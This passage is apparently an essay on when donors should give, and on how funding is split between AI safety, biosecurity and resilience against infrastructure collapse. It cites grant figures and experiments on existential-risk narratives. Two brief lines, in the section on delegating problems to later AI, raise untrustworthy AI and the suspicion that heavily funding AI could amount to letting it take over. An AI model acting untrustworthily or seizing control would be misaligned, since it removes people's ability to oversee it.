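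In Manifund's *Contra MacAskill on saving money for the intelligence explosion*, Carol N proposes that a large donor give away 30–50% of a philanthropic budget before the end of 2029. MacAskill had suggested in a draft that the donor might give about 5%. Many future donors already hold shares in AI companies, so their money would grow as fast as the waiting donor's. Suppose a donor gives $1 billion this year and supplies half of all the funding. If the donor instead waits for a tenfold return, the $10 billion might join $1 trillion a year from everyone else. If each doubling of resources is worth the same, as Cotton-Barratt assumes, giving this year does about 70 times as much good as waiting.

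That comparison depends on newly rich donors giving to the same causes on an unprecedented scale. But the general point fits MacAskill's own worry that learning to give well may take years of real-world trial, which extra thinking can't shorten. He favours spending now on whatever will let a donor give faster later, and he thinks the case for waiting is much weaker for small donors. *We need unhobbled donors* likewise urges individual donors to give before the expected new money arrives, because small projects will be less neglected afterwards.

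Whether to leave a problem to later AI depends on several conditions. The danger must not strike before the AI is ready, so preparing for next year's pandemic can't wait. People must also be able to trust the AI's answers, so they can't rely on an untrustworthy AI to work out how to make AI trustworthy. Carol N suspects that giving AI hundreds of billions of dollars to solve this problem would amount to letting it take over.

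The solution must also not depend on slow physical work. AI might design a better backup for a water system in an afternoon, but workers would still have to build it and staff would have to practise using it. Nor should anybody be able to gain a lasting advantage in the meantime. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that people can't always delegate the challenges of an intelligence explosion to later AI, and their list includes AI-enabled autocracies and races to seize resources in space. If a small group has already taken power, it will decide which questions the AI works on.

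Work on asteroids can wait, since the yearly risk is tiny and astronomers have found nearly all the large ones. Pure theory can also wait if its results matter only after AI arrives. Much of the work to protect against a disruption spreading through connected systems is risky to delay, because manual fallbacks and spare equipment take years to put in place and the disruption could come first.

### Where one large funder's money goes

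Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, is one of the largest funders of work on AI safety and engineered pandemics. The table gives the figures from its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*.

| | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical AI safety, security and building the field | $168 million | $351 million | On track for over $1 billion |
| Biosecurity | $30 million | $65 million | Over $150 million so far |

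A single AI grant of $160 million for Resolution, a new alignment research organisation, is about as large as all the biosecurity grants reported for 2026 combined. AI has received roughly five to seven times as much as biosecurity each year.

Cotton-Barratt's rule can give a rough idea of whether that is too much. Over the three years, AI received about six times as much money as biosecurity, while Ord's 10% estimate of the risk from AI is three times his estimate for engineered pandemics. If the two problems are equally hard and these grants were the only funding, another dollar would do about twice as much good in biosecurity. If the risk from AI is nearer 17%, as Ord's newer timeline might imply, that advantage almost disappears. Governments also spend money on preventing pandemics, which further weakens the case for moving private money to biosecurity.

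The rule gives implausible results for a field with almost no money. If a project on worldwide infrastructure collapse had received $1 million, its next dollar would rank above a dollar for AI safety even if the danger were a thousand times smaller than the danger from AI. But a field that small may have nobody able to use the money.

One funder's grants also don't show how much the world spends on any danger, and Coefficient Giving's update doesn't cover nuclear war or infrastructure. To find out whether disruption of hyperconnected technology is neglected, researchers would have to separate spending on ordinary security from spending on preparation for extreme cases. A bank that pays for antivirus software and a second data centre is protecting itself against an outage of hours or days, during which it can still rely on suppliers, engineers and the power grid. Preparing for an extreme case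 would mean working out how a country could distribute food if payments, phones and electricity failed for months, both there and in neighbouring countries.

Work on connected disruption would look crowded if it included all cybersecurity spending, but might look almost empty if it included only preparation for extreme failures. Neither total would be quite right, since staged updates and good backups make both small and large failures less likely. But Manheim's point about companies' incentives suggests that the gap is in preparing for extreme cases, where other people would bear most of the loss. The same distinction applies to pandemics, where a hospital's budget for seasonal flu does little to stop an engineered disease.

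Headcounts need similar care. An engineer who keeps a power station running reduces the chance of a blackout but may never have considered how to restart the grid without help from abroad. A useful count would record how much time people spend on extreme cases like this, whatever their job title.

Coefficient Giving reports that staff time, not money, is the main limit on its impact. It now requires fewer steps to approve a grant, and it took 12 days from the first conversation to approve $10 million for an institute to draw leading mathematicians into AI safety. One of its AI teams plans for transformative AI within a few years, while the others hedge across different dates. This split is close to the portfolio Ord recommends.

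### Whether attention is a fixed sum

If people can care about only so many dangers, warnings about one will draw attention away from another. Critics have long made this complaint about warnings of existential risk from AI. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) quotes a *Nature* editorial that told readers to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday" when AI poses risks today. The paper asks in reply why people shouldn't care about both.

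The complaint holds only if several claims are all true. In one version, talk of extinction makes AI seem more powerful, which attracts investment, which draws effort away from present harms. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) questions each step. The success of ChatGPT could explain both the investment and the fear, and more investment in AI need not mean less work on its harms.

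Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether warnings about AI catastrophe make individuals less worried about AI's present harms. In three online experiments, they showed 10,800 participants news headlines that presented AI as a possible catastrophe, described its present effects on society, or stressed its benefits. The participants were in the United States and Britain, according to DIZH, a digitalisation programme of Zurich's universities. Headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about present harms such as bias. Throughout, present harms worried them more than catastrophe did.

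This is good evidence against the simplest form of the complaint. But a survey participant can worry about two things without worrying less about either, while a parliamentary committee with ten days of hearings a year has to take a day from one subject to give it to another. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the experiments leave open what happens to institutional agendas, funding, expertise and regulators' attention. It also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential governance agendas can make documented harms less visible. The experiments also compared AI dangers only with one another, so they can't show whether concern about AI reduces concern about pandemics or power grids.

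Coefficient Giving's budget doesn't look fixed. Between 2024 and 2026 its AI grants grew about sixfold and its biosecurity grants about fivefold, and it is also increasing its giving to global health and farm animal welfare. Its staff time is more limited, because a grantmaker who spends a month on an AI proposal can't spend that month on a plan for restarting power grids. A new programme on connected disruption would probably compete with AI safety for experienced people more than for public concern.
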